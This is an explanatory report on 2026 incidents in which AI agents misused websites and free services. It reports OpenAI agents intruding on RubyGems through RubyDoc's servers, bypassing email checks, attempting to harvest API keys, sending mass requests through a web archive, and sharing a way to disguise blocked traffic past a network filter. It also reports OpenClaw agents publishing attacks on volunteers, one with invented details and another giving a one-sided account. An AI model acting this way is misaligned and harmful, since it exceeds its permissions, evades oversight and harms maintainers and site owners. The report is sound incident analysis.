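On 9 September Satter and Seetharaman compared the work of six investigators or groups, and everyone they spoke to put the number of sites above ten. DeGraff had found at least 10. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a Californian non-profit, had counted 18 previously undisclosed sites, and Sydney Von Arx's group had credible finds on 23. Nolan's article from the same day gives 12, and Inc. Russia credits DeGraff with six, presumably from an earlier stage of the search. Reuters could not verify every claim.

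The totals differ partly because some investigators compared strings of text, others usernames, and others the subject of the questions. Investigators may also have counted sites differently. Helmut Leitner hosts five affected wikis besides DseWiki, and counting them as five sites instead of one adds four to a total. The totals include only sites where agents left text, so they would leave out a site that agents only read or probed, such as the New Mexico library. Von Arx thought every estimate was incomplete: "We have no idea how much is out there."

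### RubyGems: posting or intrusion?

Two days after that comparison, the Von Arx group published a more serious case. RubyGems is the public library from which Ruby programmers install packages, or bundles of ready-made code. Anyone with an account can add a package. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) found in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* that agents submitted more than 2,000 packages on 11 and 12 May 2026.

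The volunteers and staff who run RubyGems did not know at the time what they were dealing with. They closed registration on 12 May and described the traffic as an ongoing denial-of-service attack, which floods a site until it fails. The next day they reported that the spam had stopped and that they had removed more than 500 malicious packages. New programmers could not register for four days. Smaller batches followed, with five packages at the end of May and 83 on 18 June.

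Security companies named the episode GemStuffer and were puzzled by it, because the packages were fetching documents from British local councils that anybody could read. The method was roundabout. Whenever someone uploads a package to RubyGems, a separate free service called RubyDoc.info builds documentation for it automatically. The agents put instructions in their packages that RubyDoc's servers carried out during the build, and the instructions sent those servers to the council websites. TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* reports that the agents then packed the documents into new packages and uploaded those to RubyGems. (The headline credits RubyGems with the finding, which was the researchers'.)

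Willison (2026) quotes a comment that one agent left in its code: "malicious crawler/exfil for Southwark Jan 2026 docs via rubydoc.info worker". "Exfil" is security slang for smuggling data out, but these documents were published papers from Southwark, a London borough. Such comments are poor evidence of intent, since a model trained on a lot of security writing may produce the phrase because the code resembles code that usually carries it.

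The agents needed accounts to upload anything, and Kitts and colleagues found that the agents created many by bypassing RubyGems' email confirmation. The agents also tried to store data in RubyGems' webhooks, which notify another address when a package changes.

On 12 May some agents tried to exploit a flaw in the RubyGems server to collect other users' API keys, the credentials programmers use to publish packages. Nobody else is known to have found the flaw until July, when RubyGems patched it. The researchers confirmed with the RubyGems team that the attack could have worked, but only against a user who had the right version of the software and logged in through the right server within an hour of the attack. RubyGems reviewed its records extensively and found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw, though the researchers do not entirely rule it out.

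OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own. In a statement that Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reproduces, the company said that they had used RubyGems "to access the internet" for "benign tasks" and to retrieve public information. If so, their own access was presumably limited, which would partly explain why they went through RubyDoc's servers, where the connection was open.

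The statement does not mention the keys, and it describes the agents' other actions by their purpose. A benign purpose is relevant to the agents' intent, but RubyDoc's machines still ran a stranger's instructions for a job that RubyDoc had never offered to do. Uploading 2,000 unwanted packages might pass for spam, but running code on another service's servers to reach the web is intrusion, and so is trying to collect other people's credentials, even if the attempt fails. The RubyGems case is therefore different in kind from DseWiki, where the attempted attacks failed and nearly everything else the agents did was post text.

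### Free services as unpaid go-betweens

The services in these cases were built for different kinds of people, but all were useful to agents because they do something for strangers without requiring a reason. Urlquery opens an address, RubyDoc processes a package, and a link shortener records a visit. Some services gave agents a connection, others gave them storage, and RubyGems and RubyDoc together gave them both. Requiring a reason would defeat the purpose of most such services, because someone with a suspicious link, for example, wants an answer in a minute.

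Agents also used a national web archive in this way. Arquivo.pt preserves Portuguese web pages and lets anyone save a page immediately. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) found that on 17 June agents sent more than 200,000 requests through the archive to a US Department of Education site that holds civil-rights data on schools. One request was a crude SQL injection attempt, which failed.

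The agents were probably trying to answer a question from DeepSearchQA, a public set of research questions that Google compiled to test AI systems. It asks which of four southern states had the most school counsellors per pupil reported as a victim of racial harassment. Answering it takes eight figures, two for each state. If all the requests were for that question, the agents made about 25,000 requests per figure. Many agents were probably working on it at once, and many of the requests were guesses at which code the site uses for which school year. The department said it had seen no effect on its services.

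Requests that agents send through Arquivo.pt appear to come from the archive. If a site owner notices 200,000 of them and blocks the sender, the archive can no longer save the site's pages, and its future readers lose them. The block hinders the agents little, because they can switch to another intermediary.

Library and Archives Canada received 899 requests through the same archive on 28 May and 9 June, concerning divorces between 1905 and 1911. Thirteen of the requests carried attempted attacks, which apparently failed. The researchers do not confidently attribute these requests to OpenAI. They have found no case, in either set of records, in which agents reached information that was not already public. Researchers continue to find other cases, including one that Riley (2026) reported at the end of September in *Researcher links 16,000 scans of a UN statistics portal to OpenAI agents*.

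Other developers' models do this too. Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a running list, includes a volunteer's finding from October that agents built on xAI's Grok and on models from the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu tried to register on a US Environmental Protection Agency site and get past its bot checks while working through public test questions. The volunteer did not establish that any of them got past the checks. Another entry describes searches of five historical newspaper archives through urlquery, but the model and operator are unknown.

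A free service used this way can start asking strangers who they are. URLAbuse, another site for checking suspicious addresses, now requires people to fill in a form, then wait for a review and an email before they can check a link. It gives "repeated misuse of the platform and heavy automated traffic" as the reason. Its notice is undated and does not mention AI agents, so the traffic may have come from ordinary scripts.

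## What happens when an agent says openly that it is one?

On DseWiki, the names that agents gave themselves were at best a clue to what they were. Two agents that private operators ran through OpenClaw in early 2026 identified themselves more openly. TomWikiAssist wrote articles for Wikipedia and stated on its user page that it was an AI agent. MJ Rathbun offered code to the software project Matplotlib and also identified itself as an OpenClaw agent. Volunteers turned both away, and both agents then published posts attacking the volunteers.

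### TomWikiAssist's two weeks on Wikipedia

The account began editing English Wikipedia in the first week of March 2026. According to *TomWikiAssist*, an article in the newsletter The Wikipedian, the account worked on AI safety and long-term forecasting and created several new articles. These included "Constitutional AI", about Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles, and "Scalable Oversight", about supervising AI systems whose work is hard for people to check. The Wikipedian judged a third, "Long Bets", to be a competent summary that would pass a casual review but not an expert one.

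The agent, which ran on Anthropic's model Claude, disclosed what it was only after volunteers who check new articles had recognised AI-written text and flagged it on 6 March. ForkLog, a technology news site, reports that an editor called SecretSpectre contacted the account, which replied that it was an AI. The agent also put a notice on its user page that included the sentence "I take responsibility for verifying the accuracy and sourcing of all content I add."

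An editor then posted a string of characters that makes Claude refuse to continue, and the account stopped posting. The disclosure had helped, because the string works only on Claude. Ilyas Lebleu, who edits as Chaotic Enby, blocked the account.

A blocked account can usually still write on its own discussion page. Less than a week later, the blocking editor asked there what the agent had been for. It answered at length the next day and gave its operator's full name, which nobody had asked for. Another editor posted the string again, this time without effect, and the agent responded with a complaint under Wikipedia's conduct rules. It objected to the string and to the word "clanker", a slur for robots. It also described requests for its operator's identity as an attack on a private person, although it had already published the name. Wikipedia then removed its access to the discussion page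 as well.

The agent then wrote about the episode on a blog and on Moltbook. In the blog post, it called the block fair and the editors hostile, and left out the complaint.

### How a bot gets permission

Wikipedia has allowed bots since 2002, when a program called rambot turned US census data into short articles about towns. As of May 2024, its bot policy treated any program that makes changes without further human decisions as a bot, however slowly it edits.

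Someone who wants to run a bot on Wikipedia first creates a separate account for it. The account's name should make clear that it is a bot, and its page must point to the operator's own account. The operator, who should be an experienced editor in good standing, then files a public request describing exactly what the bot will do, with links to evidence that other editors want it done.

Next, a member of the Bot Approvals Group, made up of technically skilled volunteers chosen by the community, usually allows a short trial. The operator watches the bot during the trial, reviews its edits and repairs its mistakes, while other editors ask questions. The group then approves or declines the task. If it approves, an editor with the power to change account rights marks the account as a bot, and the operator may run the bot for that task. A completely new task usually needs another request.

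Any administrator may block an account that makes automated edits without this approval, and ForkLog gives the lack of approval as Lebleu's reason for the block. The quality of the articles didn't matter; an editor quoted in the policy compares approval to a driving licence, which even a good driver needs. The agent had also broken a separate rule, in force at the time, against using AI to write new articles from scratch. That rule also applied to people pasting in text from a chatbot.

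An application would probably have failed. The policy generally bars unsupervised bots from making changes that depend on context, which include even spelling corrections. A request must also describe the task in advance. Rambot's operator could have done that in a sentence, but an agent that picks its own subjects has no fixed task for other editors to agree to.

The notice on the user page also wrongly assigned responsibility to the agent. Under the policy, the operator is responsible for a bot's edits and must repair any damage, and the agent could not change that by announcing otherwise. The policy asks for the operator's Wikipedia account, which can be under a pseudonym, not a legal name. The agent posted a full name, which created a new problem because Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing an editor's identity and nobody on the page could tell whether the name was correct.

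### What Bryan Jacobs decided, and what the agent did

The operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent, a financial modelling company. He told the news site 404 Media that important subjects were missing from Wikipedia and that he thought the agent could do a decent job of adding them, Gizmodo reports. Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia's AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026), which also cites 404 Media, reports that he told the agent to contribute to articles it found interesting. So Jacobs chose the website and the kind of work, while the agent chose the subjects and published edits without his approving each one.

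The agent's blog gives the same account. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes the agent writing there about its articles, "I chose them." This adds little to what Jacobs said, since a language model could produce that sentence whoever chose the articles.

Some Wikipedia editors doubted that TomWikiAssist was a real agent. One of them replied that editors would have to treat a person pretending to be an agent the same way. That is true of the block, but if a person was pretending, the headlines claiming that an AI agent fought back against the people who had banned it were wrong.

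The evidence of Jacobs's involvement is strongest at that point. The editor named in the agent's complaint searched its public code history and found signs that the operator had changed the code between the two uses of the string, which would explain why it worked only once. Jacobs also said he might have suggested that the agent write about the episode, according to Particle.news' *Wikipedia Blocks AI Agent as Editors Enforce New Ban on LLM-Written Text*. A person may therefore have had more influence on the angry posts than on the articles.

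### MJ Rathbun and the Matplotlib maintainer

Volunteers maintain Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. By early 2026 they were receiving so many poor contributions written with AI that they required a person to be involved in any new code and to show an understanding of it.

In February, MJ Rathbun submitted a small change meant to make the library faster, and Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed the request under that rule. Shambaugh called the closure routine in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. He explained in a second post that he had found the possible improvement himself and spent longer writing it up than it would have taken to make the change. The project sets such tasks aside for beginners to learn on. The maintainers later decided that the gain depended too much on the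 machine, so they wouldn't have merged the change from anybody.

The agent replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. It had looked through his past contributions to argue that he was a hypocrite, speculated that he felt threatened by AI, and invented some of the details. In a second post, it listed lessons from the dispute, including that a contributor's history could be used against them. The agent later apologised and kept submitting code to other projects.

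The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack, in a statement that Shambaugh published with his own analysis. They called the agent a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on a virtual machine with its own accounts and switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did. The operator had told it to find and fix bugs, check for replies on a schedule and blog often about its work.

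Day to day, the operator sent the agent messages of five to ten words. When it reported that someone had commented on its code, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up. After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to act more professionally and left it running.

The statement included the agent's SOUL.md, the file that defines an OpenClaw agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and told it to hold strong opinions, champion free speech and not stand down when it was right. It also told the agent not to be an "asshole", and nothing in it instructed the agent to attack anyone. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, since getting a model to behave badly usually takes elaborate tricks.

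OpenClaw agents can edit this file, and the operator could not say when some of the instructions in it had appeared. Shambaugh thinks the operator probably wrote several of them, because they contain human-looking spelling mistakes, and that the agent added others.

### How far can the operator be believed?

Shambaugh put the odds at 75 per cent that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, 20 per cent that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5 per cent that a person wrote it while posing as an AI. These are his own estimates, and he was the target, but he set out the evidence for each.

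Part of that evidence is a record of the agent's activity on GitHub, where Matplotlib keeps its code. In a third post, Shambaugh showed that the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack 8 hours in. A person is unlikely to have done this by hand. But the operator could still have sent an instruction during those 8 hours, because an agent that was already running could have carried it out without breaking its rhythm. Shambaugh accepts that this is possible.

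The agent's apology and the absence of further attacks are some evidence against a prank. But the operator is anonymous, gave what Shambaugh called a half-hearted apology, and could have made up the whole statement. Nobody outside has the messages between the operator and the agent.

Daniel Feenberg, a reader commenting under Bruce Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), argued that nobody can call an agent autonomous without seeing its prompt. He added that an AI, like a typewriter, can't take responsibility, so any blame belongs to the person. The published file only partly addresses his first objection, because it is unverified and leaves out any messages the operator chose not to mention.

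Feenberg's second point holds even if the operator's account is entirely true. An operator who tells an agent to answer criticism in public without checking with them first has decided that nobody will read the answers before they appear. The operator is responsible for that decision even if they did not foresee an attack on a named person.

The agent posted an argument against holding its operator responsible. It wrote that an employer can retrain or dismiss a subordinate, while an operator can do little more than add a line to the prompt. But an operator can also switch the agent off. Shambaugh asked for this, and the account then went quiet.

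### What the volunteers gained from knowing

Disclosure saved Wikipedia's editors time. Once TomWikiAssist had admitted that it was an AI agent, they could apply the bot policy without first having to prove that a program had written the articles. Shambaugh likewise knew from the start that a program had written the attack on him, so he did not have to worry that an obsessive stranger meant him physical harm.

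TomWikiAssist's admission saved editors less work than it might seem, because they had already recognised the writing in its articles. On 19 March they reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which ignored warnings and used residential proxies, services that route traffic through home internet connections. They blocked it too, although it had not admitted to being an agent.

Neither agent had permission to contribute, and disclosing that it was an agent did not change that. Wikipedia requires approval for a stated task, and Matplotlib required the involvement of a person who understood the code. Both had published these conditions before the agents arrived.

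Other people still had to clean up after agents that disclosed what they were. The block stopped TomWikiAssist from correcting its own articles, so other editors had to do it. Shambaugh spent hours on the day of the attack writing a reply to get an accurate account online quickly. About a quarter of the comments he saw still took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog.

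The technology site Ars Technica then made things worse by publishing quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to Shambaugh. The site withdrew the article, and the reporter apologised and accepted responsibility. Shambaugh contrasts this with the agent's apology, which committed nobody to anything. The agent's operator was still unknown at the time and could have remained so.

An agent's operator also has reasons not to disclose that it is an agent. When TomWikiAssist named its model, editors learned which string might stop it, and when it admitted to being automated, they had grounds to block it immediately. An operator who mainly wanted articles to survive would do better with an agent that never mentioned what it was and edited at a human pace. Sites that want agents to be honest would have to offer something in return, such as a realistic way to get approval.

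### The rules since then, and the case for letting agents help

On 20 March, English Wikipedia's editors voted 40 to 2 to bar the use of language models to write or rewrite articles, according to Quartz. The earlier rule had covered only new articles written from scratch. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, reports that Lebleu proposed the change and was concerned about agents as well as people. "An AI agent can just run wild 24 hours per day," Lebleu said. But editors had been debating protection against agents since mid-February, before TomWikiAssist's first edit, so its editing cannot have prompted the discussion.

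Editors may still use a model to suggest corrections to their own writing, provided it adds no content, or to help translate articles from languages they know well enough to check the translation. Under the guideline, writing style alone is not enough reason to act, since some people write like a chatbot. An agent's admission is therefore more useful to editors, who could otherwise only suspect. Since September, Wikipedia's visual editor has also warned users who paste in text with traces of chatbot output, though an agent that edits through the API would not see the warning. None of this prevents an operator from editing without approval, as OpenAI did on Wikimedia sites.

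Matplotlib kept its existing requirement for human contributors. According to Particle.news, the maintainers restricted the discussion thread to project members and restated the requirement, citing the burden of reviewing code. Shambaugh wants measures beyond what a single project can provide, including ways to trace an agent to its owner.

Jacobs saw no great harm in what he had done. He thought Wikipedia's editors were refusing to face the reality of AI, according to Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy*. MJ Rathbun's defenders similarly argued that maintainers should judge code on its merits, whoever or whatever wrote it. One commenter on Shambaugh's blog said Shambaugh could have avoided the dispute by rejecting the change for its weak performance gains.

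Judging contributions on merit makes more sense when people can check them quickly and nobody is waiting to learn from the work. Volunteers have to spend time finding out whether code is any good, and an agent can submit more of it than they can read. In this case, the task was also meant to teach a newcomer, which even perfect code from an agent would not have done.

*The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence* describes how an editor, Tilman Bayer, asked OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking to look for errors in each day's featured article, one of Wikipedia's most carefully reviewed pages. It suggested 56 possible errors in a month, nearly two per article. In AFP's *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says*, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales suggested that agents could alert editors to niche news that people would otherwise miss, but said he would not let them edit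 directly. In both cases, a person, usually a volunteer, still has to check each suggestion before it changes an article.

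## How do outsiders find out whose agents they were?

TomWikiAssist admitted to Wikipedia's editors what it was, and MJ Rathbun's operator eventually came forward. Most of the agents in the 2026 cases made no such admission and their operators did not come forward, so outsiders had to work from the traces the agents left. They wanted to know whether an AI agent was responsible, who ran it, and whether a person had prompted the particular act. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Bryan Jacobs ran TomWikiAssist, for example, but outsiders don't know how far he prompted its angry posts.

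### Signs of an agent

Seetharaman and Satter report that the researchers who found the DseWiki messages recognised agents by their superhuman speed and their focus on the kind of technical questions AI companies use to test models. Whoever posted the messages also called themselves and one another agents.

The posting speed shows that nobody was typing, but an ordinary script could post just as fast and could also print the word "agent". The accounts' reactions are better evidence that they were run by AI agents. They answered one another's requests and named their backup pages to stay ahead of the moderator. A script would have chosen such names only if its author had foreseen the order in which the moderator would delete pages.

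A reader needs a fairly long record to see such reactions. If a page holds three or four lines of text that nobody answered or deleted, an agent, a script or a bored person could have written them.

### The evidence that the agents were OpenAI's

About half the DseWiki accounts had OpenAI-sounding names, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26". Anyone can type such a name, and a language model can be wrong about which company made it. Agents on a shared page also see each other's names and may copy the pattern, so hundreds of similar names may be no stronger evidence than one.

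The addresses in the server logs are harder to fake, because the server sends its reply to the address that made the request. About 98.5 per cent of the nearly 17,000 agent edits came from Microsoft Azure, according to ICT Business. OpenAI sometimes uses Azure, but Microsoft rents computers there to a vast number of customers, so the address doesn't show which customer ran the agents. The same agents may have made the remaining 250 or so edits by another route, since some of the messages discussed using Tor, a network that hides where a request comes from. Somebody else's agents could also have made them.

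One post explained how to get a blocked request past the agents' network filter by disguising it as traffic to Microsoft's storage service, which the filter allowed. Willison infers that all the agents' web traffic passed through a filter that OpenAI ran. The advice was useful only to agents behind the same filter, which suggests that one operator ran them all but doesn't show who it was.

The questions the agents were answering, with their rounds and time limits, look like a developer's training or test tasks. A marketing firm or a hobbyist is therefore unlikely to have run the agents, but several developers set such tasks, and others can run public test sets too.

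The best clue in the public records is that visits came from OpenAI's own networks just before the June activity stopped. The researchers interpret these visits as OpenAI shutting down its own agents. Seetharaman and Satter also mention repeated visits by employees after the episode. Outsiders can rent Azure addresses but not addresses on a company's own network, and OpenAI's staff had little other reason to visit an almost dormant wiki.

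Still, the visits would also make sense if a customer ran the agents on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's staff investigated and cut the customer off. OpenAI would then be the developer but not the operator. The test-like questions and the scale make this somewhat less likely, but the logs alone aren't enough to rule it out.

Two anonymous sources also told Reuters that the agents were OpenAI's and that company officials had known for weeks. Their account is evidence independent of the wiki, though readers can't check it. As Willison points out, "people familiar with the matter" means that Reuters' reporters and editors found the sources credible. In its first response, OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation and said the activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach. It could hardly have known the two were unrelated without knowing something about the activity.

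OpenAI's later confirmation that the agents were its own is stronger than all the earlier evidence, because a company has no obvious reason to claim embarrassing agents that belong to someone else. The confirmation does not show that every post on the wiki came from OpenAI's agents, and outsiders have no comparable admission for most of the other sites.

### How weak clues add up

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how far an investigator could have got before the confirmation. Suppose the investigator starts by treating OpenAI and four other companies as equally likely to have run the agents. OpenAI then has a one-in-five chance, or odds of 1 to 4.

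By Bayes' rule, each clue then multiplies the odds by the chance of seeing it if OpenAI ran the agents, divided by the chance of seeing it if someone else did.

| Clue | Chance if OpenAI ran them | Chance if someone else did | Ratio | Odds for OpenAI so far | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any clue | | | | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Edits come from Azure | 90% | 30% | 3 | 3 to 4 | 43% |
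| Names suggest OpenAI | 40% | 10% | 4 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Questions look like test tasks | 80% | 40% | 2 | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| OpenAI's networks visit just before the stop | 50% | 2% | 25 | 150 to 1 | 99% |

Azure is weak evidence because it would often appear in the logs whoever ran the agents. On these numbers, it leaves OpenAI less likely than not to have run them. The names and the questions raise the probability to 86 per cent, but an investigator who accused OpenAI on that basis would still be wrong about one time in seven. The visits are decisive because they would be so rare if OpenAI had nothing to do with the agents.

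The multiplication is valid only if the clues are independent, meaning that once we assume who ran the agents, one clue doesn't make another more likely. If one operator sent all 17,000 edits from Azure, the first few hundred already show where it rents its computers, so the edits don't count as 17,000 separate clues.

Deliberate imitation also makes clues less independent. Somebody who wanted to blame OpenAI would probably both rent Azure machines and choose OpenAI-sounding names, so multiplying 3 by 4 would overstate the combined weight of those two clues. The imitator could not easily have produced visits from OpenAI's own network. An investigator should therefore consider how hard each clue would be to fake.

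### The volunteers' search for more sites

Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German AI researcher, gave the published DseWiki data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere. Within a few hours he was sharing sites that the original report had not mentioned. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a volunteer group on Discord that had found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites by 10 September, according to Axios. Most finds were only a handful of posts, and many had not been independently confirmed. The volunteers had not traced most of the new sites to any company, because the posts did not show them who was running the agents.

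Satter and Seetharaman report that other investigators had slightly more evidence, and that some traced activity to Azure addresses. By the reasoning above, an Azure address adds little. A long string that also appears on DseWiki is stronger evidence of a connection, because two unrelated agents are unlikely to both produce it by chance.

But two connected texts may come from different operators. DseWiki was public throughout, so any agent that came across it could have copied a name, a link or a working method and used it on another site. A later visitor could also have posted on DseWiki itself. Copying became more likely after 4 September, when the researchers published the names, the phrases and the addresses of the pages. A June post is therefore better evidence than an October one, provided the site's own records confirm its date. The October post might come from a different company's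 agent, or from a person posting as a joke.

Volunteers can add to the confusion when they use agents to look for other agents' traces. Their agents visit the same pages, and sites that publish visitor statistics, such as the university link shorteners, may count those visits too.

A search that starts from the DseWiki data is also good at finding the same group of agents but poor at finding others, because agents that used different names and worked on different questions would not match. So if most of the agent activity found so far resembles OpenAI's, that may be because searchers were looking for activity like it.

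### Did a person prompt it?

There were too many DseWiki edits for anyone to have prompted each one. Moltbook, the forum for OpenClaw agents, opened in late January 2026, and more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. Some posted about being conscious, some founded a religion called Crustafarianism, and some wrote manifestos against humanity. It was unclear whether the agents had come up with these posts or their owners had asked for them, and observers disagreed. The security company Wiz found that the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed were linked to about 17,000 human accounts, an average of 88 agents each.

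Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to answer the question from the timing of posts. OpenClaw's heartbeat timer wakes an agent at regular intervals, which Moltbook's instructions set at four hours or more, and the agent then reads the forum and may post. But an owner can tell an agent to post at any time. Li reasoned that an agent left to itself posts at regular intervals, and that irregular timing shows a person stepping in.

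Li measured how unevenly an account posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap, a ratio called the coefficient of variation. Four gaps of 4 hours each give a score of 0, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, which have the same average, give about 1.3. Li classified accounts below 0.5 as autonomous, accounts above 1 as human-influenced, and the rest as unclear.

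The first version, dated 7 February, covered 7,807 accounts with at least three posts. Li classed 27 per cent of them as autonomous, 37 per cent as human-influenced and 37 per cent as unclear (the figures are rounded). Five days later Li published a revision that used more days of data, required at least five posts per account, and measured timing from posts alone, because agents may reply to a mention at once. The autonomous share fell to 15 per cent and the human-influenced share rose to 55 per cent, with 30 per cent unclear. Li attributes the change to the longer window and the improved timing measure. Even so, a result that changes this much in five days is a rough estimate at best.

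The revision also leaves out the 82 per cent of authors who posted fewer than five times, so the percentages describe the more active minority.

### Where the timing test goes wrong

Li's test assumes that an agent left alone posts at nearly every waking. If it only sometimes finds something to say, and so posts at each waking with a fixed probability *p*, its score tends towards the square root of 1 − *p*. An agent that posts half the time scores about 0.71, which the test treats as unclear. To score below 0.5, an agent must post more than three-quarters of the time, so one that posts less often fails the test even if its owner never intervenes.

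Regular timing does not prove autonomy either. A person can schedule prompts, as Li acknowledges, and a simple script is more regular than any agent. The accounts classed as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, but a minimum of four hours between wakings allows only six wakings a day, so many of these accounts were probably following another schedule.

A security breach then took Moltbook offline for 44 hours, and afterwards every owner had to log their agent in again. Li uses this as a natural experiment. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Li takes this as confirmation that people run the irregular accounts by hand.

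The outage itself would have made many returning accounts look irregular, unless Li removed the long gaps it created. Li describes using the gaps between all of an account's posts, and an account that posted both before and after the outage has one very long gap. If an agent posts exactly every four hours for 20 gaps and then has one gap of 44 hours, its score rises from 0 to above 1.4, which puts a perfectly regular agent in the human-influenced group. The experiment also picks out owners who were paying attention, and an attentive owner may still leave the posting to the agent.

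The revised paper is inconsistent about the outage. It keeps the 36.9 per cent for comparison, although its own overall figure is now 55 per cent. According to one passage, human-influenced accounts returned first, but according to another, agents on the heartbeat resumed before their owners. Its start and end times for the outage are about 68 hours apart, perhaps because one of the dates is wrong by a day.

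Li had no accounts known to be autonomous or prompted to check the test against, so it needed other evidence. In the first version of the paper, irregular accounts more often belonged to Twitter users with no followers and posted more promotional material. Neither link held in the larger data set. Li now treats timing, content and ownership as separate aspects of human involvement. That may be right, but it leaves the doubtful experiment as the main support for the test.

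Li's best-known conclusion is that people were behind the posts that made headlines. None of the six themes, such as consciousness and Crustafarianism, began with a clearly autonomous account. But in the first version, only four of the six accounts that started them had posted enough for Li to classify. If 15 to 27 per cent of accounts are autonomous, four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous one about 30 to 50 per cent of the time, so the timing of these four accounts' posts is weak evidence for Li's conclusion. The conclusion may well be true, and it is also supported by the human marketing accounts that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found behind several viral screenshots.

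The finding about comments is much firmer, because it doesn't depend on the heartbeat. Four accounts wrote 131,399 of the 405,707 comments that Li collected up to 5 February, or 32 per cent. Nearly all the comments with usable dates came on 5 February, at more than one a second. When two of the accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between them was 12 seconds. Independent agents would be very unlikely to keep that up, so somebody was coordinating the accounts. Li first concluded that this was a single operator, but in the revision found the comments more varied than usual and allowed for several operators or deliberately varied prompts.

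The 32 per cent applies only to Moltbook's first days. Moltbook recorded 3.86 million comments over the full fourteen days, and the same 131,399 comments are little more than 3 per cent of that total.

Li's method classifies whole accounts, so an account with perfectly regular timing may still include a post that its owner dictated, and an irregular one may include many that nobody asked for. Shambaugh ran into the same limit with MJ Rathbun, whose 59 hours of steady activity did not rule out an instruction partway through. The method would not work on DseWiki, because the agents there were working against a time limit instead of waking every four hours.

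### What the developer's own records could settle

A developer that records its agents' tool calls can check whether they sent a request that appears in a website's log. If each developer checked, this would settle most of the volunteers' unattributed finds. If only OpenAI checked and found no match, the request could still have come from another company's agent or from one that an individual runs on their own machine.

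OpenAI has told outsiders little of this kind. When Reuters asked how many sites its agents had used, the company did not answer directly but said it was carrying out a broader review. The Rundown AI's *Earlier OpenAI agent swarm raises fresh safety and disclosure questions* lists the exact models, the full scope and the date of discovery as unresolved.

Outsiders also can't be certain which of OpenAI's agents these were. Fortune reports that the researchers think they were a different group from the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because these agents had permission to use the web and the Hugging Face agents had to escape a closed environment. But the periods overlap. Willison dates the message board that the Hugging Face agents used to around 8 May, three days before the first test edits the researchers found on a wiki. OpenAI's records would show whether the two groups shared a model,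 a training run or any messages.

They would also settle the question that Li tried to answer from timing, because they contain the instructions and any later messages from staff. If staff had told agents to share their notes, or had noticed the wiki and let the run continue, that would appear in them but not on DseWiki.

Such records help only people who have access to them. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let in two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. Nolan reports that OpenAI set the terms, giving them a few days on site to review roughly one week of activity. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Nolan that such groups depend on the company for access and want to keep its goodwill. Public logs provide a partial check on what a company chooses to release. If OpenAI published a list of affected sites,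 anyone could compare it with what the volunteers found and ask about any site missing from the list.

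## Can a site recognise an agent when it arrives?

The researchers who traced OpenAI's agents had page histories, server logs and several weeks to compare them. But a site that wants to let agents read but not post has to recognise an agent during its visit, sometimes from its first request.

### Labels and address lists

The easiest test is to read the user-agent string. Many crawlers include their names in it, and OpenAI publishes the names of three of its crawlers so that site owners can look for them. An agent that works through a real browser may send the browser's string instead. For *ChatGPT agent's user-agent*, Willison (2025) asked ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI product that operates a browser for its customers, to visit a page on his site, and logged the request. The string described Chrome on a Mac, although another line of the request gave the operating system as Linux.

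An agent that identifies itself as an ordinary browser is not necessarily trying to deceive the site. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft internet standard, notes that an agent running on Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, may have to present itself as Chromium for pages to display properly. The site then can't use the user-agent string to tell the agent from people using the same browser.

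A site can check the name a visitor gives against the network address its request came from. Microsoft offers a tool that shows whether an address belongs to Bingbot, its search crawler. Willison used it to confirm that Bingbot had visited his page about a minute after ChatGPT agent did. The tool correctly identified the visitor but could not show why it had come. Willison first concluded that ChatGPT had leaked the page's location to Bing, then found that a Cloudflare setting he had switched on was alerting search engines to new pages.

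Address lists work less well for agents. An agent on a customer's own computer uses that customer's home connection. An agent on a rented cloud machine has an address that belongs to the cloud company. This was the problem with the Azure addresses on DseWiki. Meunier and Major add that a block of dedicated addresses is expensive and may have a bad reputation from earlier use.

### Marker text on 20 test sites

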